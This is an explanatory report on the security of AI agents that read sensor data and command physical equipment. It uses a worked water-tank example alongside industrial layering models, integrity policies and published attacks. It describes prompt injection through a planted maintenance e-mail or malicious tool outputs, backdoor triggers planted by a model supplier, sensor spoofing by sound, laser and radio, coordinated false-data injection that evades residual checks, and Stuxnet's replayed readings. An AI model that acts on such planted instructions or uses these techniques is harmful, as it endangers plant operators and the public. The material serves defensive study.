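# Security of AI agents that read sensor data and act in physical and digital systems

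## What these agents are and what integrity means for them

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that takes in data, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Many agents do only digital work, such as writing code, answering customers or moving records between databases. Others also take in camera images and instrument readings, and some of their tools can start motors, open valves or change a building's temperature. The security of this second group depends on how false data and planted instructions get into the agent, and on what the machinery does in response.

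Researchers have not settled on a name for these systems. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses "physical AI" for systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "embodied AI" for robots, self-driving vehicles and interactive agents. The billions of connected meters, cameras and thermostats in the Internet of Things mostly sense and report, whereas physical agents close the loop between sensing and action (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026, *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*).

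### A water tank run by an agent

The tank agent is an invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. Its water tank is 4 m high with a base of 2 square metres, so it holds 8 cubic metres. A pump adds 0.5 cubic metres a minute, and an outlet drains the same amount when its valve is open. A real outlet would drain faster when the tank is full, but the example assumes a constant rate. Three sensors measure the level and a camera films the tank. The agent reads all four, along with the maintenance e-mail. It files reports and commands the pump and the valve.

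The level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the base. With the pump running and the valve open, the level stays constant. If the valve closes while the pump is running, the level rises by 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 m a minute, and a half-full tank overflows after eight minutes. If the pump stops while the valve is open, a half-full tank empties in eight minutes. A person standing beside the tank would have time to step in, but a person who reads the agent's report an hour later would be much too late.

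### One reading, followed round the loop

A level sensor turns the height of the water into an electrical signal. Ordinary software converts the signal into metres, adds the time and the sensor's name, and places the result in the model's input, next to the camera image, the latest e-mail and the operator's standing instructions. The model processes all of this together, and its output may include a tool call, a structured line that names a function and its values, such as "start pump". More software passes the call to a controller, the device or program that turns a command or a setpoint (a target value, say a level of 2.5 m) into signals for an actuator. The actuator is the part that moves, in this case the pump's motor or the valve. Water flows in, the level rises, and the next reading reflects the effect of the last action.

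Because of this return path, an early error matters more than it would in a one-off answer. Ma and colleagues argue that small perception errors can grow as they go around such loops, because the software rarely passes a measure of its uncertainty from one stage to the next. An agent then acts on an uncertain reading as if it were certain.

*Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026) divides the agent's side of the loop into perceiving, reasoning, planning, acting and learning. A simple thermostat also has a loop, but it doesn't reason or plan. It compares one number with one threshold, whereas the agent can weigh several kinds of evidence, break a goal into steps and pick a different tool for each step. Sevinç and colleagues note that some of these tool calls have physical effects, unlike those in a purely digital system.

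The controller stays in the chain partly because models are slow. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and cites a design for controlling chillers that took about two seconds per step. That is fast enough to choose which chiller to run over the next ten minutes, but too slow for a motor that needs correcting many times a second. A natural division of labour is therefore for the model to pick the target and the controller to keep the system there.

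Controllers and the computers and networks that go with them are called operational technology (OT), the equipment that runs a physical process in a place such as a water plant or a factory. E-mail and reports are handled on office systems. Plant engineers usually separate the two with boundaries between layers, and the Purdue model is the best-known plan for doing so. The tank agent works with both OT and office systems.

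### Kinds of model

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and it can produce tool calls because they are also text. A vision-language model takes images as well as words, so it can answer a question about a photograph of a gauge. A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction into movements for a robot's arm or legs.

One system can contain more than one of these. Human Progress's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reproduces a description of Google DeepMind's robot model. In that description, the model does the high-level reasoning and can call Google Search, a vision-language-action model, or functions written by a customer as tools. A model designed this way can search the web or move a limb by calling a tool from the same list.

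Some industrial agents contain no language model. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator first, and keeps those that earn a higher score. An agent that takes in only numbers cannot receive written instructions, but false numbers can still mislead it.

Models that do read text are open to prompt injection, in which the model follows text, speech or an image in the agent's input as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. Ma and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of strict isolation between the operator's rules and other input from users or the environment. The tank agent, for example, receives its standing instructions and a stranger's e-mail as text in the same input.

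### Robots, buildings and plants

The robot example is Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) described how Spot walks around industrial facilities to thermometers, pressure gauges and chemical sight glasses (small windows that show the liquid inside a vessel) so that the Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model can read them. Boston Dynamics has built the model into Spot for this purpose, according to Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* (2026). During these inspections, the robot moves around but does not operate the plant's valves. An earlier version of the model directed Spot as it picked up shoes and soda cans in a living room, and Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To-Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains that engineers did not program each step. That was a demonstration that grew out of a hackathon, not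 a deployment.

AI software already changes equipment settings in buildings. At three grocery warehouses in North America, software from BrainBox AI runs the heating and cooling autonomously. Energy use fell by nearly 15%, according to the companies' own figures in Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025). The companies planned to extend the software to more than 30 sites and to begin pilots in grocery stores in 2026. At home, Google's Gemini can now start a household routine when a camera detects an event that the owner has described in plain words, as Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports. The resulting action is usually minor, such as turning on a lamp.

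Among plants, the clearest case is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which belongs to the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several of its reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal at the plant. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and then connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. The Japanese company ENEOS took a more gradual route at a chemical plant. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators first reviewed each recommendation and typed in the settings they accepted, and the team let the software act directly only after a long period of this.

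Language models have not got as far in published research. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, four reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation. Twelve of the fifteen studies on control ran only in simulation. Two of the four pilot studies cover the same project, a trial in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama described in *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025). The software turned temperatures, staff positions and complaints about comfort into a prompt, and the model returned temperature settings for seven air-conditioning units. The occupants could then apply those settings at the thermostats, so a person remained in the loop. As Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge, peer-reviewed work trails practice, and their count stops in March 2026. But in the trade press, Control Global's *Setting up for agentic AI* similarly describes the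 process industries as cautious and experimenting where little can go wrong. An agent that reads e-mail and runs a pump without a person in between is technically possible today, but good evidence of one working in a plant is hard to find.

### Why integrity comes first

Security specialists divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to read data can read it. Availability means that data and equipment are there when someone needs them. Integrity means that data and commands are correct, and that only those entitled to change them have done so. Data can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, a sensor clogged with silt sends a wrong number that will pass a check for tampering.

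In the tank example, wrong readings are more dangerous than leaked or missing ones. If the level readings leak, an outsider learns how full the tank is, which does little harm, though it might help in timing a later attack. If the readings stop, the loss is easy to notice, and a very simple program can stop the pump and close the valve so that the water stays where it is. Wrong readings may go unnoticed. Suppose all three sensors show 1 m while the water is really at 3.9 m. Starting the pump with the valve closed is sensible at 1 m, when the water would take twelve minutes to reach the rim, but at 3.9 m the tank overflows in 24 seconds. Ma and colleagues make the general point that the same action can have drastically different results in different physical states, so choosing a sensible command depends on accurate readings.

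Physical actions also tend to be harder to undo than digital ones. An operator can reopen a valve in a moment, but that does not recover the water that has already overflowed or dry out the electrical cabinet below. A damaged database can often be restored from a backup, which is not an option for a damaged pump. The difference is one of degree, because digital agents can also do irreversible things, such as leaking a file.

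This ranking depends on having a safe way to stop. A drone in the air has no equivalent of closing the valve, and if the tank fed a fire-sprinkler system, an empty pipe could be as bad as a flood. In those cases availability matters as much as integrity, but not more, because a drone that stays in the air on false readings is no safer than one that falls.

Security deals with harm that someone causes on purpose, so it also differs from functional safety, which deals with things that fail and with equipment that must still respond correctly when they do. In a preliminary test with GPT-4, now an old model, Sawada and colleagues saw a failure that involved no attacker. They gave the model four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20°C, with a cooling target of 22°C, and asked how far to open each cooling valve. The model's answer gave the 19°C room more cooling than the 23°C room. Only about 30%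 of the trials gave values in a consistent order.

Safety engineers can often estimate the probability of failure, but the estimate no longer holds when there is an attacker. If each level sensor has a 1% chance of being wrong on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. An attacker who can alter the cable that all three share can make them all wrong on any day they choose. The flood and the loss of integrity are the same in both cases, which is why safety and security both use the term "integrity".

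### Who might attack, and from where

What an attacker can do to the tank depends mostly on what they can reach.

| Where the attacker stands | What they can reach | An example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| In the surroundings | Whatever the sensors and camera pick up | Holds a printed notice up to the camera, or disturbs a level sensor |
| On a network link | Readings and commands in transit | Changes the level on its way to the agent, or the command on its way to the pump |
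| Behind a document or message | Text that the agent reads in the course of its work | Sends an e-mail dressed up as a maintenance request |
| Inside an outside service | Whatever the agent exchanges with another company's system | Takes over the provider that hosts the e-mail |
| At the model's supplier | Training data, the model itself and its updates | Plants a hidden trigger before the model reaches the site |

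These positions require very different levels of access. To send the e-mail, an attacker needs only an address and no access to the site. An attacker who works through the surroundings must be near the tank or leave an object there, but doesn't need to break into any computer. Ma and colleagues describe attacks that use printed patches or rearranged objects and so bypass digital defences entirely. Network attackers need a way in, which connected devices have often provided. Morabito and Tatipamula recall the Mirai botnet, which turned millions of insecure cameras and video recorders into a tool for attacking others. The camera watching the tank could be just as insecure.

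The supplier's position is probably the hardest to gain and the hardest to detect from the site. Ma and colleagues distinguish attacks on a running model from those that plant a trigger during training. The planted behaviour stays dormant in ordinary use, so a customer's acceptance tests may well miss it, and every customer with the same model has it too. An attacker can also hold more than one position, since a contractor with a key to the pump house very likely also has the maintenance team's e-mail address.

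## Layered security models and what each layer takes on trust

Engineers defend a plant against attackers like these by dividing it into layers and controlling what passes between them. A layer is a part of the system with its own function and level of trust. An attacker who starts with only an e-mail address must then cross several boundaries to reach the pump. The usual plans for such layers leave some things unchecked because they date from a time when the components inside the layers were simple.

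### The Purdue model

Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of companies at Purdue University developed the Purdue model in the early 1990s, according to *What is the Purdue Model?*. It was a reference model for enterprise architecture, meant to help people plan, build and maintain an industrial company's systems. Garton (2019), in *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation*, dates the first version to December 1990. The model sorts equipment into levels by what it does, with the physical process at the bottom and the business at the top. The table mostly follows joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, which regard the model as still widely accepted.

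| Level | What belongs there | At a water company |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and anything else that touches the process | Level sensors, pump motor, outlet valve |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically | The controller that starts and stops the pump |
| 2: local supervision | Software and screens for watching and directing one process | The operator's screen for the tank |
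| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings | The record of every tank's level |
| 4: site business systems | Planning, stock and other office work | Maintenance schedules and orders |
| 5: enterprise network | The company's wider network | Company e-mail and billing |

Descriptions of the top levels differ. The two agencies treat levels 4 and 5 together, while Garton uses level 5 for cloud services and suppliers' remote support.

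The levels became a security plan when companies had to decide where to put their firewalls, which let through only approved connections. An industrial standards committee, ISA-99, adopted the levels as a way to divide networks, according to a book from Packt. SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* argues that control equipment should treat the company's office network as untrusted, just as the office treats the internet. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) describes the Purdue model as now the de facto standard for designing secure OT networks.

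The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, bases its traffic rules on these levels. Firewalls should allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so a computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at level 2 or below. E-mail and internet access are normal on the office network but should not be allowed on the OT network. Many plants also put a buffer network, called the demilitarised zone, between levels 3 and 4. Garton notes that the original model had no such level and that it became essential as office and plant systems grew more connected. An office computer can read a copy of the plant's data from a server in the buffer without connecting to the plant. For stronger protection, NIST suggests a gateway that lets data through in only one direction.

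At the water company, a level reading would travel from the sensor to the controller, the operator's screen, the historian, the buffer and finally a manager's laptop. An attacker who took over the laptop with an e-mail would have to go through the same systems in reverse order and get past a different set of rules at each step.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

Two pumps on the same Purdue level can differ greatly in importance, for example if one feeds a fountain and the other a hospital. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, allows for this. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop the series together, according to ISA's *Quick Start Guide*. In IEC's summary, a zone is a group of assets based on risk, and a conduit is the communication between zones. The hospital's pump could therefore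 have its own zone.

A risk assessment gives every zone and conduit a target security level from 1 to 4, according to the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 covers attacks that use sophisticated methods and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 adds large resources and strong motivation. LMU distinguishes this target from the level a component is capable of and the level actually achieved on site. If the pump's zone has a target of 3 but achieves only 2, the owner has to close the gap with better equipment or a compensating measure such as a locked room.

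The technical requirements for each level fall under seven headings: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricting the flow of data, responding to events in time, and keeping resources available. System integrity includes checks on the format and range of inputs. A range check would reject a reading of 9 m from a tank 4 m high, but it would accept a false reading of 1 m.

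Under Garton's rules for zones, companies should filter and monitor traffic at every entry point and inspect encrypted traffic there. The control zone may not connect directly to the public zone, through which outside e-mail arrives. Servers and clients should not be accessible in more than one zone. This last rule is hard to apply to an agent that reads e-mail and runs a pump.

### Layers for connected devices

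Systems of cameras, meters and thermostats outside industry rarely have a Purdue-style plan. A common description divides them into three layers instead. The perception layer contains the sensors and actuators, the network layer carries the data, and the application layer contains the software that uses the data, such as a phone app that displays a tank's level. Designers can match a protection to each layer, for example tamper-resistant hardware for the devices, encryption for the network and a login for the app.

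Sevinç and colleagues divide the same kind of system by where the computing takes place: on the device, on nearby servers, or in the cloud. Data, events and feedback go up through these tiers, while goals, plans and commands come down. A conventional plant works in much the same way, sending readings up to the office and settings down to the pump.

### Rules about which data may influence which

Purdue levels and zones mainly govern who may connect to what. An older line of research deals with influence, particularly how to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Kenneth Biba set out its best-known rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military computer security then focused mostly on secrecy. Secrecy rules do not protect one of Biba's examples, a database of transport routes that many ordinary programs may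 read but that has to be right in a national emergency.

In Biba's model, subjects are the running programs and objects are the files and other stores of data. Someone outside the system assigns an integrity level to each. An object's level reflects the damage that its corruption could cause, and a subject's level reflects how far its user deserves trust. If i(s) is the level of a subject s and i(o) the level of an object o, the strict integrity policy has two main rules:

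- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- s may write o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

A program can read only from its own level or above, and write only to its own level or below. It can call another program only if that program is at its own level or below. The write rule guards against direct sabotage, which Biba compared to an assault with a knife, and the read rule guards against indirect sabotage, which he compared to poison in someone's food.

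Together the two rules prevent information from reaching an object with a higher level than the one it came from, however many programs handle it. Suppose a program s reads object A and then writes to object B. The read requires i(s) ≤ i(A) and the write requires i(B) ≤ i(s), so i(B) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(A). If another program reads B and writes to C, the same argument gives i(C) ≤ i(B), so i(C) ≤ i(A), and likewise for longer chains.

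The read rule prevents programs from reading much of what they might need. Biba's low-water-mark policy relaxes it. A subject may read anything, but its level then becomes the lower of i(s) and i(o). For example, a program at level 3 that opens a file at level 1 drops to level 1 and can no longer write to anything at level 2 or 3. Biba called this "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and must start afresh to recover. This could force a pump controller to restart halfway through filling a tank, which would be disruptive at best.

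Biba's ring policy is looser still. Integrity levels stay fixed and only the write rule remains, so a program may read anything but has to check what it reads. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, this policy trusts the program to process its inputs correctly. Conventional controllers are probably closest to this policy, since they accept readings from cheap field devices and rely on their own programs to handle them properly.

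Under Biba's strict integrity policy, information could flow from the equipment near the pump to the office network but never back, because the equipment needs the most integrity and the office network the least. A one-way gateway enforces this. But most plants need production orders and new settings from the business side, so less trusted data influence more trusted equipment every day.

David Clark and David Wilson described a way to permit this in a 1987 paper on commercial data processing. Their model came from bookkeeping, where only approved procedures may change the accounts and no single person should control a whole transaction. A procedure may accept untrusted input only if someone has certified that, for every possible value, it either converts the input into valid data or rejects it. Raising the trust given to data after a defined check of this kind is now called endorsement.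 *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) is the edited record of a workshop held in October 1987 in response to the paper.

For example, the office might send an order to fill the tank to a certain height. The certified procedure could accept only numbers from 0.50 to 3.50 with two decimals. That leaves 301 possible orders, and an engineer can consider what the pump would do for each.

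### Assumptions about readings and components

None of these models lists its assumptions. The six below are an interpretation, based on what must be true for the rules to protect the pump. Other readers might divide them differently, and the models' designers acknowledged some of these limits themselves.

The true-reading assumption is that a reading from the right sensor is true. In a NIST example, a power plant's managers rate the loss of integrity in sensor data as high-impact. They give the same rating to the loss of availability, which NIST considers the greatest concern in OT generally. The rating determines how strongly the plant protects the data from tampering, but does not affect whether the reading was correct when the sensor produced it. Biba's levels have the same limit, since they apply to the store or the program rather than to the individual reading. Biba also acknowledged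 that the guarantee holds only if people assign the levels properly.

An engineer who makes this assumption can secure the cable and the computer but leave the few centimetres between the water and the sensor unprotected. This was usually reasonable for a conventional controller, because the sensor stood behind a fence and its errors came from silt, wear or drift. Regular calibration and comparison with a second instrument could catch many of these errors, and nobody was deliberately making both instruments err in the same direction.

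Under the data-only assumption, sensor readings cannot act as instructions. Sevinç and colleagues describe two flows, data up and commands down, and it is natural to treat them differently. Engineers examine commands closely because a command can move a valve. They check data for format and range but can leave its meaning unexamined. A conventional controller compares a level of 2.7 m with a limit of 3.0 m, and no level reading could make it open a different valve or send a file. The exceptions were software bugs that let malformed input run as program code, and programmers could fix those one at a time.

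In Biba's model, running a program counts as reading it, because a subject gets its instructions from the program. The strict read rule therefore covers both instructions and data. Only looser arrangements, such as the ring policy, let a trusted component read untrusted data on the assumption that the component will remain unaffected.

Engineers also assume that each component can do only a small set of things, known in advance. NIST's advice on monitoring relies on this fixed-function assumption. Because OT traffic is more predictable than office traffic, a plant can record its normal traffic and raise an alarm at anything else. NIST also advises owners to keep the key switch on controllers in the "Run" position except during programming. On many models, this prevents anyone from changing the program.

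A conventional controller repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs, often many times a second. The program can have faults, but because it is fixed, the controller won't start using its access to a pump or valve in new ways. Reviewing the program once, and again after every change, therefore covers most of what can happen.

### Assumptions about the system as a whole

The composition assumption is that if the rules allow each command individually, the combined result will also be allowed. Biba's report starts from a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access an object and allows or denies it. In its basic form, the monitor compares each request with a list of objects the program may access. A firewall checks connections in a similar way. Biba used the chain of inequalities above to prove that the composition assumption holds for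 information flow, but the proof does not cover physical effects. The rules allow both starting the pump and closing the outlet valve, yet together these commands make the tank overflow.

Engineers who rely on this assumption can check each command on its own while the plant is running, without considering the order or combination of commands. They could do this in conventional plants because engineers had examined the combinations beforehand and designed the plant so that the assumption held. Garton lists HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, among the standards for the lowest levels. In a HAZOP, a team asks at each point in the design what would happen if, for example, the flow were too high or went the wrong way. The team often responds by adding an interlock, a fixed rule in the controller or the wiring. At the tank, an interlock could stop the pump whenever the water is above 3.5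 m and the outlet is shut.

Network boundaries depend on the checked-crossing assumption, that everything passing between layers goes through a boundary able to inspect it. NIST's rule about neighbouring levels and Garton's rules for entry points would have little value if traffic could bypass them. Biba likewise required every access to go through a reference monitor. If this assumption holds, engineers can leave most of the traffic inside a zone unchecked. NIST warns that conventional network security tends to trust users once they are inside, and that the devices between zones do not stop an attacker from moving around within one.

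The boundary must also be able to interpret the messages that cross it. NIST warns that encryption can leave a detection system unable to tell whether a message is malicious. Messages to conventional controllers were easy to inspect. Many of these controllers use old protocols such as Modbus, in which a message to change a setting specifies a numbered register and the value to write to it. A suitable firewall can check both against a list. A maintenance e-mail is much harder to check because the harmful part may be an ordinary polite sentence.

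### Defence in depth and the need for separate failures

The last of the six, the independence assumption, is that layers fail separately, so an attacker has to defeat each one. Defence in depth, the practice of placing several different protections around important equipment, relies on this assumption. NIST arranges these protections in five layers: security management, physical security, network security, hardware security and software security.

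An attacker's chances of passing each barrier can be multiplied together only if the barriers are independent, unlike the tank's three level sensors, which shared a cable. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of passing each of three barriers, the chance of passing all three is one in a thousand when they are independent, but still one in ten if a single stolen password opens them all. IEC 62443's security levels cannot provide the probabilities for this calculation. The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, describes a security level as a qualitative degree of security, and qualitative grades cannot be multiplied.

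Independent layers let engineers keep weak components in use. NIST acknowledges that OT equipment often stays in service for a long time and that replacing all of it may be neither affordable nor technically possible. An old controller with no password can remain in use if the network around it is well protected. This works best when the barriers are of different kinds. For example, a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 3.8 m has no network connection, so an attacker who controls every computer on the site still does not control the switch. Garton observes that safety systems at the lowest levels predate attacks on critical infrastructure and give some protection against cyberattacks, but that newer malware targets these systems.

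Security engineers can reasonably object to the claim that defence in depth requires designers to trust each layer, since they use several layers because any one of them can fail. NIST describes the basic idea as preventing single points of failure and assuming that threats have no single origin.

The objection is right about each layer taken alone. But a designer who expects the firewall to fail still relies on the next barrier to hold when it does. If whatever defeats the firewall also defeats the next barrier, the designer gains nothing by expecting the breach. Defence in depth therefore depends on the layers failing independently. Independence is a goal while engineers are drawing up the plans, but once the plant is running and the owner accepts a weak controller because of the firewall in front of it, the owner is relying on independence as a fact.

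Conventional plants sometimes fall short of it too. NIST gives the example of a remote site where only a padlock and minimal surveillance protect the network equipment. Anyone who gets past the padlock may have direct access to the OT network, bypassing the boundaries between the office and the plant. NIST also advises owners to consider extra protection for the power and communications that cameras and sensors depend on, because a single fault there can disable several safeguards at once. An engineer can look for shared cables, passwords and power supplies, and can usually separate them once they are found.

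Zero trust, a newer approach, relies less on position in the network and on boundaries between zones. The system decides on each request close to the resource concerned, including requests from inside the network, and keeps re-evaluating the decision. NIST cautions that some controllers and operator screens may not support the technology and suggests using it mainly at level 3 and above. Zero trust controls who may make a request, so a sensor with valid credentials would pass even if silt in its inlet distorted its readings. An authorised program acting on a stranger's e-mail would also pass. If that program has accounts at several levels, it is a shared point of failure that a search for common cables would miss.

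## How false sensor readings enter the agent

Sensor spoofing exploits the assumption that readings are true by deliberately making a sensor or its data report something false. An attacker with access to the plant's network can change the readings directly. In several published experiments, researchers spoofed sensors from outside with sound, light or radio, without logging in to any system.

*Physical AI* describes an agent's observations as a partial and compressed representation of the physical world. Each of the tank's level sensors represents the water as one number. Several components have to work correctly for that number to match the actual water level, and an attacker can interfere with any of them.

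### From the water to the model

Suppose one of the three level sensors is a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank. Three metres of water exert a pressure of about 29 kilopascals on it. Inside the gauge, a transducer (the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one) produces a signal of perhaps a few thousandths of a volt. An amplifier boosts the signal and a filter smooths out rapid fluctuations. The gauge then sends a current, which by a common industrial convention is 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 for a full one. For 3 m of water in a 4 m tank, the current is 4 + 16 × 3/4 = 16 milliamps. A digitiser measures the current at regular intervals and turns each measurement into a whole number. Software converts that number into metres and sends it over the network to the agent.

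An attacker near the transducer can change the quantity it measures. For example, a lamp beside a room thermometer warms the air around it, so the thermometer accurately reports the temperature of that air instead of the room's. Some transducers also respond to things they weren't designed to measure.

The amplifier and filter process a disturbance like any other signal. Long wires can pick up radio interference, which the amplifier strengthens. An amplifier also has a maximum output, so it can cut off the peaks of a strong vibration but not the troughs. The average then shifts, and later stages receive a steady offset that looks like a real change in level.

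Digitisers measure only at intervals, so a fast disturbance can look like a slow or constant one in their output. Engineers call this aliasing. If a digitiser measures 100 times a second, a disturbance that repeats exactly 100 times a second is at the same point in its cycle at every measurement, so it adds the same amount each time. A disturbance that repeats 101 times a second looks like a slow wave with one peak a second. The filter should remove such disturbances before they reach the digitiser, but not every product has a good enough filter.

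Once a sensor reading has become digital data, an attacker needs access to a communication link or a computer to change it. An agent may also receive its readings through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) warns that malicious tool outputs can influence a model this way, and that the agent's operator cannot directly control the security of a server that someone else runs. Encryption, logins and firewalls can protect this last part of the path, but they cannot stop an attacker from distorting the measurement before it is digitized.

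### Sound, light and radio

An accelerometer measures movement with a tiny mass on springs. In *WALNUT*, Timothy Trippel and colleagues (2017) played sound at 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could shift the output of 75% of the models and control the output of 65%. They used a five-dollar speaker to add false steps to a fitness tracker, and a music file to steer a toy car through a phone app that relied on the phone's accelerometer. They traced the weakness to the amplifiers and filters that process the signal from the mass. The tests used consumer devices at close range, but drones and walking robots also use accelerometers to keep their balance.

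Microphones respond to light as well as sound. *Light Commands* (Sugawara et al., 2020) showed that varying the brightness of a laser aimed at a voice assistant's microphone produces the same kind of signal as a spoken command. The attack worked at distances of up to 110 m, and from one building to another through a window. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim. The command makes no sound, so a person in the room would hear only the assistant's reply.

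Satellite navigation works by timing very weak radio signals, and for most of its history the civilian GPS signal has had no authentication. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin tested this weakness on a 65 m yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. Their equipment on board sent false signals slightly stronger than the real ones. The position shown on the bridge drifted gradually, and no alarm went off. The crew responded correctly to the displayed position, but each course correction took the yacht further from its intended line.

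Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, reports that malicious laser signals can insert false points or whole phantom obstacles into lidar output. Yulong Cao and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software. Indiscriminate false points did not produce an obstacle, because the software's machine-learning stage did not classify them as one. The team had to calculate a pattern of points that the software would classify as an obstacle, and this method succeeded about 75% of the time. In simulation, the phantom obstacle could make a moving car brake hard or keep a stationary one from setting off.

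Most of this evidence comes from researchers who chose the product, the distance and the angle. It shows that the attacks are possible, but gives much less information about how often anyone could carry one out in a working plant. Satellite navigation is the exception, since airline crews near conflict zones have reported false positions on ordinary flights.

### Why a signed reading can still be false

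Cryptography helps protect sensor readings against an attacker on the network link. The sensor uses a secret key to compute a short code from the reading, the time and a running counter, and the receiver checks the code. If an attacker changes 3.0 m to 1.5 m on the way, the check fails. If they resend yesterday's reading, the counter is wrong.

But the code can cover only what the digitiser produced. If sound or light disturbed the signal before that point, the sensor signs the false value, and the signature is valid. The same is true of pictures. Hatami and colleagues describe Content Credentials, a standard that binds a record of origin and edits to an image or recording. If a camera that follows this standard were pointed at a photograph of a gauge, the credentials would correctly show which camera took the picture, when, and that nobody had edited it since, even if the tank's real gauge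 showed a different reading.

A signature supports trust in the source of a reading, which is what Biba's integrity levels describe. Endorsing an individual reading requires checking its content against something else.

### False readings that agree with one another

Systems usually check a sensor reading against other readings. Power grid operators have done this for decades. They can't measure every quantity directly, so software estimates the state of the grid from many meters and flags any meter whose reading doesn't fit the estimate. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows that a class of deliberate attacks can get past this check.

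Let x be the quantities the operator wants to know, z the meter readings, and e the ordinary measurement errors. A matrix H describes how each reading depends on x:

z = Hx + e

If the meters are equally reliable, the standard estimate is the least-squares one, x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. The residuals, r = z − Hx̂, are the differences between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. An alarm goes off if they are too large.

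Now an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses them so that a = Hc for some c. The results are:

- new estimate: (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
- new residuals: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate moves by c, but the residuals do not change. Making the alarm more sensitive doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts the unaltered readings also accepts the false ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that an attacker could introduce arbitrary errors into certain quantities without setting off the alarm.

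At the tank, x is just the water level. Each of the three sensors measures it directly, so H is a column of three ones and the least-squares estimate is the average of the three readings.

| What the attacker does | Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residuals (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 |
| Lowers the first reading by 1.5 m | 1.5, 3.1, 2.9 | 2.5 | −1.0, 0.6, 0.4 |
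| Lowers all three by 1.5 m | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 | 1.5 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 |

An alarm set at 0.3 m easily detects the attack on one sensor but misses the attack on all three. If the agent then starts the pump with the valve closed, the water reaches the rim in four minutes instead of the ten the agent predicts.

Each meter out of the attacker's reach imposes a condition on c, because the false amount there has to be zero. At the tank, one such sensor forces c to be zero, so the attacker needs all three. A grid has many unknown quantities, and some non-zero c always exists if fewer meters are out of reach than there are unknowns. With 50 meters and 20 unknowns, any 31 meters are enough, because only 19 remain. Far fewer are often enough, since the reading of a meter on one power line depends mainly on conditions at the two ends of that line.

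The attack is difficult because the attacker has to know H, which means knowing how the grid is connected, and has to be able to alter the right meters. The derivation also uses a linear approximation, so the residuals would change slightly on a real grid. Even with these limits, readings that agree with each other can still be false.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, used false readings against the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis of the worm's code by the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, describes two separate attacks, one on the pressure in the centrifuges and the other on their speed.

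For the pressure attack, the worm infected the controllers that protected the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The operators' screens showed a plant running normally, and the alarm software received the same recording. The original control program kept running, but it also received the recorded values, and its outputs no longer reached the valves.

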